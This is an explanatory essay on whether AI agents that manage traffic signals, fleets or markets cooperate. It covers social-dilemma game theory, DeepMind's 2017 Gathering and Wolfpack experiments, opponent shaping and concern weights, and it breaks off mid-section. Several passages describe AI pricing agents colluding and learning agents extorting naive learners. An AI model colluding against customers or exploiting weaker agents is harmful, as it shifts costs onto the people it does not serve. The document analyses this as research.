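# Can AI Systems That Run Traffic and Markets Cooperate, and Would Empathy or Emotion Help?

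## The question and the concepts it rests on

Research on cooperation among AI systems concerns programs whose choices affect one another because they share something, such as a road network or a market. It draws on computer science, economics and psychology. Reporters took up the subject in February 2017, when DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, published a study of learning programs in two simple games, one about gathering apples and one about hunting in a pack. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) suggested in the laboratory's announcement, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, that such work might one day help people understand and control complex systems such as the economy, traffic and the environment.

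Press coverage focused on these possible applications. Consumerist's *Will Our Robot Overlords Work Together Or Work Against Each Other?* opened with AI systems put in charge of the economy and traffic, and asked whether they would have the "empathy, reasoning, and emotions needed for cooperation", a question it attributed to DeepMind. Morris (2017) concluded in Fortune's *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate* that "some form of empathy should be on programmers' to-do lists".

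The study tested neither empathy nor emotion. DeepMind's researchers asked when selfish agents cooperate, and varied factors such as the supply of apples and the size of the programs' neural networks. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) mentions that psychologists have linked human cooperation to trust, mood and regard for others, but says its own programs have no internal variables that directly correspond to any of these. With no empathetic program for comparison, the experiment could not show whether empathy would have helped. Morris objected that real people are not consistent maximisers, so the games may reveal little about human systems like the economy. That objection is weaker if programs trained to maximise something manage those systems, though generalising from a grid of apples to a city's roads is still a large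 step.

### Who owns the managers

An AI manager is a program that controls part of a shared system, such as a traffic signal, a vehicle fleet, a price or a trading account. The answer to the 2017 question depends a good deal on who these managers work for, though the question is worded as if they were all alike.

A city that runs every signal within its limits can give all the controllers one goal, such as minimizing total delay. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, describes this as a single principal (the person or body an agent acts for) deploying several agents. The controllers may still settle on incompatible plans, or training may not reveal which controller's action caused a jam, but these are engineering problems. No controller furthers its goal by making another's junction worse, so there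 is no conflict for sympathy to reduce.

Suppose two delivery firms, a taxi company and a navigation app share the same streets. Each manager may serve its owner faithfully and the streets may still jam, because the owners want different things. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. Each manager's best choice depends on what the others choose, and economists call such a situation a game.

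An AI system might also set the rules that others follow. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between an individual trying to cooperate and a planner trying to improve the outcome for a whole population. One of its examples is an AI that calculates which congestion charge would benefit people most. Such a regulator needs concern for others in its objective from the start, because its purpose is to improve road users' welfare. The hard parts are deciding whose welfare counts and predicting whether drivers will find ways around the charge.

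Real systems mix these arrangements. A city may run its own signals as a single operator, but if it shares a ring road with the next city, the two cities are in a game with each other.

### How a selfish agent learns, and why two of them defect

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Designers often express the goal as a reward, a number that the program receives after it acts. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and comes to choose more often those that have brought the most reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. For example, a signal controller might observe the queues on four approaches, lose a point for every waiting car, and learn when to change the lights. If its reward counts only its own queues and leaves out those at the next junction, it is a selfish agent, a term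 that implies no moral judgement here.

Suppose two firms, each a selfish agent, run the traffic signals in neighbouring districts. Each can either hold some traffic back at the boundary (cooperate) or release all of it into the other's streets (defect). The points below are invented, and only their ranking matters. Each cell lists firm A's points first and firm B's second.

| | B holds back | B releases |
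|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A releases** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 points by holding back too and 5 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by releasing. Releasing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to testify against each other. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. If one firm switched to holding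 back, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a firm that defected alone would raise its payoff from 3 to 5.

When A releases its traffic while B holds back, A gains 2 points and B loses 3. B's loss is an external cost, a harm that the actor does not bear. Such situations belong to a wider class that economists and psychologists call social dilemmas, in which each agent has reason to act against the others, though all would do better if all cooperated. The agents need not be selfish in the everyday sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same problem can arise for players who rationally pursue any goals. Two ambulance services, each devoted to its own patients, could block each other's routes.

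### Greed and fear

Cooperation is easier to reach in some other social dilemmas. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. The table compares the three games, with Stag Hunt payoffs from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Chicken payoffs from Leibo and colleagues.

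| One player's payoff when | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| it defects, the other cooperates | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| both defect | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| it cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Greed (first row minus second) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Fear (third row minus fourth) | 1 | 3 | −1 |

Greed is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear is what it loses by cooperating with a defector. Both are differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* explicitly sets aside the feelings these words suggest, so a program with no inner life can defect "out of fear" in this sense.

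The prisoner's dilemma is the hardest of the three because it contains both motives, fear and greed. The Stag Hunt contains only fear. Hunting stag together and hunting hare apart are both equilibria. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to do either can expect an average of 2 points from hunting stag but is certain of 3 from hunting hare, and so may well choose hare. Chicken contains only greed, and in its two stable outcomes one driver swerves while the other goes straight.

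In the Stag Hunt, a convincing assurance that the other player will turn up is enough to produce cooperation. The same assurance fails in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because a player who is certain of the other's cooperation does best by exploiting it. Cooperation there requires changing the payoffs or binding the players. One way to bind them is through commitment, a credible restriction on one's own later choices. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a driver who blocks the cars behind while waiting for a parking space. The driver would gladly let them pass if they could commit to not taking the space.

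### Cooperation, coordination and collusion

Agents cooperate when they give up a private advantage, or accept a risk, for a result that is better for them jointly. Opportunities to cooperate are common. Dafoe and colleagues note that there are 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, and that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

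Coordination means matching actions, and it can fail even when everyone wants the same thing. A country can drive on the left or the right, as long as everyone does the same. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of an older language model, GPT-3.5, one trained on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle (pull right) and the other on Indian rules (pull left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experimenters built in the conflict, so the failure rate doesn't predict what would happen on real roads. The result does show that agents with a shared goal also need a shared convention, and more goodwill on either side would not have cleared the path.

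Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of others. Two sellers who both keep prices high are cooperating in the sense of the first table, with "hold back" now meaning "do not undercut", and their customers pay more as a result. Anyone who demands that AI managers cooperate therefore needs to specify with whom.

### What empathy and emotion mean for a machine

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into three parts. *The development of cognitive and affective empathy from ages 3 to 20* (Lanfranchi, Dervy and Angeard, 2026) lists them as affective empathy, which is catching another's emotion; cognitive empathy, which is working out what another thinks or feels; and empathic concern, which is the drive to help. Researchers dispute the boundaries, and one recent classification no longer counts most of cognitive empathy as empathy. For understanding decisions, the useful distinction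 is between predicting another's state, sharing it, and valuing the other's welfare.

A system can easily have one of these without the others. A pricing program may predict its customers' behavior very well without valuing their welfare. Sharing another's state does not always lead to help either. *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* cites evidence that people who take on another's distress sometimes avoid the sufferer. The three games show why the distinction matters for AI managers. Good prediction can make cooperation possible in a Stag Hunt, because each hunter can foresee that the other is coming. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, a perfect predictor still defects, and only the third part, valuing the other's outcome, gives it a reason to cooperate.

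Emotion needs a similar distinction between what it does and how it feels. An octopus under threat inflates itself, and biologists can study the state behind that behaviour without knowing whether the octopus feels afraid. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, treats emotions as functional states that control behaviour when reflexes are too rigid and deliberate planning is too slow. He derives their features partly by asking what an engineer would build into an artificial system to do that job. He adds that this method leaves open whether animals have feelings. In this functional sense, an emotion is an internal state that changes an agent's priorities and choices as anger or guilt does in people, whether or not the agent feels it.

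Researchers already apply this sense of the word to AI. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found internal representations of emotion concepts in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A commentary, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), puts their number at 171 and says they causally affect what the model writes. The Anthropic researchers use the term "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. The commentary asks the narrower question of whether these states function as emotions do in living creatures, which would require more than influencing the model's output.

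### One number for concern

The valuing part of empathy has a simple mathematical form. Let an agent maximise

own payoff + *w* × the other's payoff,

where *w* is the concern weight. At 0 the agent is selfish, at 1 it counts the other's outcome as fully as its own, and below 0 it is hostile and will pay to do harm. Economists have used versions of this formula for years. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) applies it to the prisoner's dilemma and calls the weight pure altruism, while *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) calls it empathy, although it covers neither prediction nor shared feeling.

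An agent can give each of the others a different weight. A delivery fleet might give its own vans a weight of 1 and a rival's vans 0. Two sellers who gave each other a high weight and their customers none would behave like a cartel. The same scale can also describe rules, since a toll that charges drivers for the delay they cause pushes a selfish driver towards the choice a considerate one would make without the toll.

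The formula omits fairness and the tendency to repay good with good and bad with bad. It also omits what each agent knows about the other's weight, and *Social Preferences and Cooperation* argues that players can rarely know this exactly outside a laboratory. This matters wherever fear is a motive, because a considerate agent that doubts its partner may still defect.

### Five answers

People who have worked on the problem give five broad answers to the 2017 question.

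1. The situation decides whether agents cooperate, through what it rewards and how hard cooperation is to learn, so designers should look there before they look at the agents' character.
2. Designers should build agents that value others' outcomes, with a concern weight above zero.
3. Emotions in the functional sense, such as guilt and anger, make cooperation reliable by holding an agent to it when cheating would pay.
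4. Prices, contracts and rules can bring selfish agents to the same result, and nobody need give them any concern for others.
5. In a market, agents should compete, because the cooperation that helps sellers harms buyers.

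## First view: the situation decides whether agents cooperate

On the first view, whether a selfish agent, one whose concern weight is zero, acts peacefully or aggressively depends on the payoffs, on whether it will meet the same agents again, and on which behaviour is easier to learn. If so, a city that wants its signal controllers and delivery fleets to cooperate should change the conditions they learn in, and does not need to give them any concern for one another.

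The experiment behind the 2017 headlines is the classic evidence for this view. Its neural networks were small by current standards, with two layers of 32 units each, but researchers still use its definitions and its style of game. Its results are more specific than the press coverage suggested.

### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move, but a real signal controller makes thousands of small choices about when to change the lights. Only the pattern of those choices helps or harms its neighbour. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined a sequential social dilemma, in which "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies.

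The definition starts from a game whose state changes as the players act, with each player seeing only part of it. Researchers pick out two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, and work out what each kind earns in the long run against each other kind. This gives four payoffs: *R* when both cooperate, *P* when both defect, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector. (In the traffic example they were 3, 1, 5 and 0.) The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state:

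- *R* > *P* and *R* > *S*, so mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited;
- 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- *T* > *R* (greed) or *P* > *S* (fear), or both.

Policies can be more or less cooperative, so researchers also need a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, with two cut-offs. A policy that falls between them counts as neither cooperative nor defecting.

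### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. A collected apple grows back after a fixed time. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice disappears from the game for a fixed period. Hitting a rival earns no points, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself for a while.

In Wolfpack, two agents (the wolves) hunt a third (the prey). When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward. The reward is larger if both wolves are there, which reflects the idea that two wolves can defend a carcass from scavengers better than one.

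Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. It usually took the action with the highest estimate but occasionally took a random one to explore. The agents learned independently, each treating the other as part of its surroundings. In Gathering, they trained for 40 million steps, divided into episodes of 1,000 steps.

The researchers measured aggression in Gathering by how often an agent fired while both agents were in play. Agents became more aggressive when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Both effects follow from the payoffs, since removing a rival is worthwhile only if apples are scarce and the rival stays away long enough. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even the agents most prone to attack in other conditions left each other alone. The differences appeared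 early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were nearly always increases.

In Wolfpack, a larger bonus for joint captures and a larger capture radius each led the wolves to hunt together more often. Some pairs met first and then chased the prey together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before capturing it.

### Similar payoffs, opposite responses

To find out what kind of dilemma each game contained, Leibo and colleagues estimated its payoffs from the trained policies. For Gathering, they treated policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They then ran games with every pairing of the two types and averaged the rewards until the estimates settled.

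Where the result was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Greed arose because an agent could remove its rival and take all the apples. Fear arose because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, as well as Stag Hunts and Chicken at other settings.

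When Leibo and colleagues enlarged the agents' neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The researchers explain this by what is hard to learn in each game. In Gathering, collecting apples peacefully takes little attention to the other agent, but hitting a moving rival with a beam takes skill, so agents used the extra capacity for aggression. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simple and hunting together requires keeping track of a partner, so agents used the extra capacity to cooperate. The researchers inferred these differences in difficulty from the rules and did not measure them separately, but the explanation accounts for both results.

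*Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma*, a blog post from REINS, a research project on responsible AI at Utrecht University, says it is fairly obvious why the agents cooperate more in one game than in the other: "Of course it all depends on the game." It also warns against crediting the system with compassion, since all the system does is optimise a function. That warning is sound, and the first view depends on it. The post is less convincing when it calls the difference between the games obvious. It reports the effect of complexity the wrong way round, saying that complexity increases cooperation in Gathering and reduces it in Wolfpack. And according to the 2017 paper, both games include prisoner's dilemmas, so an analyst who looked only at the payoff table would have predicted the same behaviour in both.

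For AI managers, this means we can't say in general whether more capable systems will cooperate more. Suppose a signal controller can easily push its queue over the district boundary, but timing a run of green lights with the controller next door is hard. A more capable controller might then cooperate more, because it could manage the timing. If the hard task is instead to predict a rival fleet's routes and block them, added capability could reduce cooperation.

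### Why patience helps in theory and hurt in the experiment

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents have no reason to cooperate. Repeating the game can give them one, because an agent that defects in one round may be worse off for it in later rounds. How much those later rounds matter depends on the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a reward for each round it has to wait. γ can also stand for the chance that there will be another round.

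Suppose the two traffic firms from the first table play indefinitely, and each threatens to defect for ever if the other defects once. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. A firm facing it can compare two totals:

cooperate throughout: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ)

defect now: 5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ / (1 − γ)

Multiplying both by (1 − γ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or γ ≥ 0.5. In general the threshold is (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*), which here is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1). An agent more patient than this will cooperate out of self-interest, as long as it believes the threat. The argument fails if both firms know which round is the last. Neither can threaten to punish the other after that round, so both will defect in it whatever happens earlier. This removes the threat from the round before, and so on back to the start.

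Patience had the opposite effect in the 2017 experiment, where agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this happens in Gathering because firing the beam earns nothing at the time and the apples come later, so an agent that cares little about the future has little reason to fire. They offer no such explanation for Wolfpack.

The agents also had no way to expect retaliation, which is what makes a patient agent cooperate. They did not reason about how their behaviour would change what the other agent learned. Each policy depended only on what the agent could currently see, so it kept no record of past offences to punish.

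More recent work supports this reading, because patience does help selfish learners that can remember. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives when cooperation is stable among reinforcement learners that see what both players did in the previous round. The result for the grim trigger matches the textbook threshold, but learners that explore sometimes defect by accident, and under this strategy one accident ends cooperation for good. A more forgiving strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, held up better in simulations. It cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects if they made different ones, so after a single defection both players defect once and then return to cooperating.

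Such a mild punishment deters defection only if mutual cooperation pays more. The threshold for the discount factor rises to (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *P*), which equals 1 for payoffs of 5, 3 and 1. Since a discount factor must be below 1, no amount of patience is enough. If mutual cooperation paid 4 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to one third. A planner could therefore do more by slightly raising the payoff for mutual cooperation than by making the agents more patient.

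Learners may never find a strategy, even if it is stable. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point out that permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, however patient the players are. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that simple learners can escape it. Their agents remember one round and begin by always defecting, but their initial estimates of future reward are deliberately set high. Mutual defection then earns less than they estimated, so they try cooperating after it, and under suitable conditions they settle on win-stay, lose-shift. The proof covers an agent playing a copy of itself, with both using the same table of estimates, which two companies' separately built managers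 would not share.

### Who meets whom

An agent can retaliate only if it meets the same partner again. On a busy road network, a vehicle may never meet the same vehicle twice, so those who hold the first view have to explain what could replace a lasting relationship.

Reputation may be one feature of the situation that leads agents to cooperate. Geng and colleagues show that when strangers can see each other's record with probability *q*, cooperation with those in good standing is stable if γ × *q* exceeds what a player gives up by cooperating divided by what the other player gains. Here γ is patience, meaning how much a player values future rewards relative to immediate ones. Halving the chance that records are visible therefore harms cooperation as much as halving patience.

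Damage to the shared resource can also punish defection. In another of their games, any defection degrades the environment for the next round, and joint cooperation restores it. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit of payoff to cooperate, and its partner gains 5 in good conditions but only 2 in bad ones. Selfish learners can then sustain cooperation whenever γ is above one third, without remembering anything about each other. Gathering lacked this feedback because its apples grew back at the same speed however the agents behaved. The effect weakens in larger groups, where one member's behaviour matters less. With the values Geng and colleagues simulated for a group version, their formula allows stable cooperation in groups of up to four.

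Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, tested how the connections between agents affect cooperation. They placed 32 selfish deep Q-learners on networks in which each agent played a prisoner's dilemma against randomly chosen neighbours, knowing only the opponent's previous move. In randomly wired networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once more than about a fifth of the possible links existed. More cooperation remained in sparser networks and in networks with longer paths between agents.

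The repeated-game threshold helps to explain this. With the payoffs in that study, the threshold is only 0.2, and the agents' discount factor was 0.99, so they were more than patient enough to cooperate. But an agent with many neighbours will probably face a different one next time, who may follow a different strategy. Son and colleagues argue that this works much like a lower discount factor. Path length matters because defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour and reaches everyone sooner when paths are short.

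Agents cooperated more when they could choose their partners, but telling them whom they faced did not help. When agents saw the opponent's identity and one past move, fewer than 30% of encounters ended in mutual cooperation. With five or ten past moves, more than half did, about the same share as without identities. Son and colleagues say identities did harm because a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately, while a defector only has to learn to exploit the one agent it has picked.

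*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) proves when partner choice works for agents that each learn only their probability of cooperating. If pairs always stay together or always split up, the whole population drifts to defection. Always staying together doesn't help because these agents cannot respond to what a partner did. If pairs stay together only when both cooperate, cooperation can grow because cooperators tend to end up together. Oddly, keeping two defectors together and splitting every other pair works as well over two rounds.

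Both rules work only if the agents already differ in how often they cooperate. For episodes of two rounds, the benefit of cooperation multiplied by the variance in the agents' cooperation rates must exceed twice the cost of cooperation. In a market of identical selfish managers, that variance is zero, so partner choice alone would not start cooperation.

### Learning that takes account of a partner's learning

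The agents of 2017 were naive learners, meaning that each adjusted its policy as if the other agents' policies were fixed. Research on opponent shaping drops this assumption. Its best-known method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent calculates how its own choices will alter the other agent's next update, and steers that update in its own favour.

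*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which applies the idea to language models, lists LOLA's drawbacks: it requires knowledge of the other agent's learning rule, its calculations are noisy, and it accounts for only the next update. Later methods learn from experience how to influence the other agent over many updates.

Meulemans and colleagues use extortion to explain how manipulation can lead to cooperation. The most profitable policy against a naive learner is to extort it, which means rewarding its cooperation just enough that it keeps cooperating, while taking the larger share. When two extortioners meet, each pushes the other towards cooperating and neither can keep the larger share, so both end up cooperating. The agents need to meet some naive learners during training, because that is how they learn to extort.

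*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google, 2026) reports the same outcome with a much simpler method. The researchers trained agents on sequences of past moves, an approach related to the one behind language models. Each agent played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, half of them against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy. Agents weren't told which opponent they had, so they had to work it out during play and adapt. Pairs of these selfish agents came to cooperate. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents whom they were playing, both sides went back to defecting.

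An agent that adapts during play can be extorted, which can lead to mutual extortion and then to cooperation. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to adapt. Cooperation here therefore depended on agents facing varied opponents and not knowing everything about them. A designer could arrange both conditions without changing the agents' goals.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, let a program discover its own learning rule, called DUOS. An agent using DUOS learns only from its own experience and payoffs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the traffic example, two DUOS agents both cooperated in 93% of rounds over their whole training, and in nearly all rounds by the end. When a DUOS agent played a naive learner, the naive learner was cooperating 93% of the time by the final rounds, while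 the DUOS agent cooperated only 16% of the time. When the researchers replayed the runs with the DUOS agent fixed at its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. The naive learner's cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS kept changing its policy.

These results support the first view, with two reservations. First, a road network is likely to have managers of very different quality, and a small firm with a simple controller could find that its vehicles have learned to give way to a large rival's. Second, DUOS wasn't purely selfish when it trained against copies of itself, because its inventors credited both copies with the average of their two payoffs. Maximising that average is the same as having a concern weight of 1 towards the copy. DUOS therefore doesn't show that self-interest alone leads such agents to cooperate with their own kind,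 although the Google experiment, where each agent maximised only its own reward, does suggest this.

Shaping can also backfire when the game changes. In Chicken, agents trained with two earlier shaping methods had learned to drive straight and rely on the other player to swerve. DUOS did not give way to them, and most of their encounters with it ended in a crash.

### Where selfish learners still fail

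Most of this encouraging work uses the two-move prisoner's dilemma. Results from richer games are much less favorable to the first view. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) built nine sequential social dilemmas and trained standard reinforcement learners in each. The table compares selfish learners' returns with the best returns the same kind of learner achieved when its rewards included others' outcomes.

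| Game in Guo and colleagues | Main reason to defect | Selfish learners | Best with shared rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | fear | 39 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | fear | 67 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | fear | 71 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | fear | 69 | 342 |
| Mushrooms | fear | 232 | 415 |
| Gift Refinement | fear | 105 | 505 |
| Clean Up | greed | 0 | 1,780 |
| Coop Mining | greed | 446 | 741 |
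| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | greed | 144 | 260 |

Selfish learners did worst in Clean Up, where apples grow only if at least three agents clean a river. An agent that cleans loses time it could spend collecting apples, so the selfish learners ended up with nothing to collect.

The games of fear fit the first view less well. In these games, an agent does better by cooperating if all the others do, so selfish agents that were already cooperating would have no reason to stop. In Harvest: Open, agents need only leave the last apple in each patch so that the patch can regrow, yet the selfish learners earned less than a sixth of what was possible. One greedy agent can ruin the patches for everyone, and agents that all start by exploring at random are unlikely to learn restraint at the same time.

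A defender of the first view can reply that the difficulty of learning restraint is also a fact about the situation, and that these learners took no account of one another's learning. There is little evidence on whether doing so would help them cooperate, and it is mixed. Meulemans and colleagues did achieve cooperation in one dilemma adapted from the collection on which most of the SocialJax games are based. In a two-player coin-collecting game, however, the rule that Lee and colleagues discovered was almost identical to an ordinary selfish learner's and did nothing to shape its opponent's learning.

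## Second view: agents should be built to value others' outcomes

In Guo and colleagues' games, learners did far better when their rewards included what the other agents earned. Supporters of the second view see this as the general remedy. If selfish agents reach a bad outcome because each ignores the harm it does, designers should make that harm count in each agent's objective. An agent then has a reason to cooperate even in a single encounter with a stranger, who will have no chance to retaliate. On a road network where vehicles rarely meet twice, that would be an advantage over methods that rely on memory or reputation.

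This view draws on only one part of empathy, valuing another's welfare. Its defenders still have to explain how an agent would know how others are doing and what would stop less considerate agents from exploiting it.

### How much concern is enough

Take the two traffic firms again, with their payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let each maximise its own points plus *w* times the other's. If firm B holds its traffic back, firm A's options are worth

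hold back: 3 + 3*w*

release: 5 + 0*w*

so A prefers to hold back once *w* exceeds 2/3. If B releases its traffic, they are worth

hold back: 0 + 5*w*

release: 1 + 1*w*

and A prefers to hold back once *w* exceeds 1/4. Above 2/3, A does better by cooperating whatever B does. If both firms have that much concern, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

Each threshold is what A gains by defecting divided by what B loses as a result. Against a cooperator, A gains 2 and B loses 3, while against a defector, A gains 1 and B loses 4. A driver choosing a route could likewise compare the minutes it saves with the minutes it adds to everyone else's trips.

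Between the two thresholds, for example at *w* = 0.5, the agent cooperates with a defector but defects against a cooperator, because its help is worth 4 points to the defector and only 3 to the cooperator. If both firms have this much concern, the game becomes a form of Chicken, and in each stable outcome one firm holds back while the other releases. Moderate concern on both sides can therefore leave one firm making the whole sacrifice.

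The same calculation gives different answers for the other two games introduced earlier.

| Game | Concern needed to cooperate with a cooperator | Concern needed to cooperate with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | above 2/3 | above 1/4 |
| Chicken | above 1/2 | none |
| Stag Hunt | none | no amount is enough |

In the Stag Hunt, a hare hunter catches a hare worth 3 points whatever the other hunter does. Anyone who goes after the stag alone gives up those 3 points without helping the hare hunter, so no degree of concern makes it worthwhile. Concern does reduce how much a hunter must trust the partner before cooperating. A selfish hunter should go for the stag only if the partner is at least 75% likely to do so. At *w* = 1 the threshold falls to 37.5%, because the hunter also cares about leaving the partner alone with the stag. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference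 Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) cites a related proof by Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer that adding others' rewards to an agent's own makes learners more likely to settle on the better equilibrium of a Stag Hunt. This may partly explain why shared rewards helped so much in the games of fear.

### Predicting a partner and valuing its outcome

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tested concern in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the traffic example. Its agents multiply their own payoff by 1 − λ and their partner's by λ. Dividing both weights by 1 − λ gives the formula above, so λ = *w* / (1 + *w*), and the threshold of *w* = 2/3 becomes λ = 0.4.

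The agents follow active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses the actions it expects to minimise free energy. In this experiment, that amounts to maximising the sum of the weighted payoffs and a bonus for actions that reveal something about the partner. Every agent predicts its partner's next move from the history of play. An optional module also learns what the partner is like, including how cooperative it tends to be and how much concern it has. Agents choose with some randomness, but the greater an action's advantage, the more likely they are to choose it.

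The table gives the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated when they had equal concern. Each figure is an average over 20 runs of 100 rounds.

| λ | Equivalent *w* | Learning about the partner | Not learning about the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

Cooperation rose steeply around the calculated threshold. Learning about the partner helped near the threshold but made almost no difference once concern was strong. Pairs with strong concern also returned quickly to cooperation after a stray defection. Hostility made little difference in this game, because purely selfish pairs already defected together in 99.9% of rounds, while pairs with negative concern did so in every round.

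Albarracin and colleagues compared three kinds of agent to separate the effect of predicting a partner's behavior from that of valuing its outcomes. The first was selfish and did not learn about its partner. The second was equally selfish but did learn. The third learned and also valued its partner's outcomes, with a λ of 0.6 (*w* = 1.5). When paired with their own kind, the first two never cooperated mutually, while the third did so in 95% of rounds.

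This is strong evidence that understanding a partner does not replace valuing its outcome, but only for agents that plan a single round ahead, as these did. The selfish agents described under the first view cooperate because today's move affects later rounds, and these agents ignored that effect.

In another of the study's experiments, planning further ahead increased cooperation with a partner that rewarded it. The partner played tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. An agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated with it in 47.0% of rounds when planning one round ahead and in 94.7% when planning two. When both agents had equal concern, below or at the threshold, longer planning slightly reduced cooperation, because neither agent responded much to what the other had just done. The tit-for-tat test included only agents with some concern, so it does not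 show whether foresight alone would have been enough.

### When only one side is considerate

The main objection to the second view comes from the same study. When the agent with λ = 0.6 met either kind of selfish agent, it went on cooperating while its partner defected. It scored 4.99 points a round less than its partner, where the largest possible gap was 5.

In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the considerate agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway, earning 0 points a round to its partner's 5. Its objective favored this choice. With *w* = 1.5, cooperating with a defector is worth 0 + 1.5 × 5 = 7.5, while defecting is worth 1 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.5. A better model of the partner can't protect an agent from exploitation if cooperating with a defector scores higher under the agent's objective.

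How bad this exploitation is depends on whose interests count. The exploited agent and its exploiter together earn 5 points a round, compared with 2 for a pair that both defect. A city that cared only about the total would therefore prefer one considerate firm to none. But the considerate firm earns nothing, so it has good reason to replace its agent. Its rival has no reason to make its own agent more considerate, because the rival earns 5 points by defecting and would earn only 3 by cooperating.

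A designer has to decide whose outcomes an agent values and how much, since sellers that valued each other's outcomes but not their customers' would act as a cartel.

### Concern that depends on the partner

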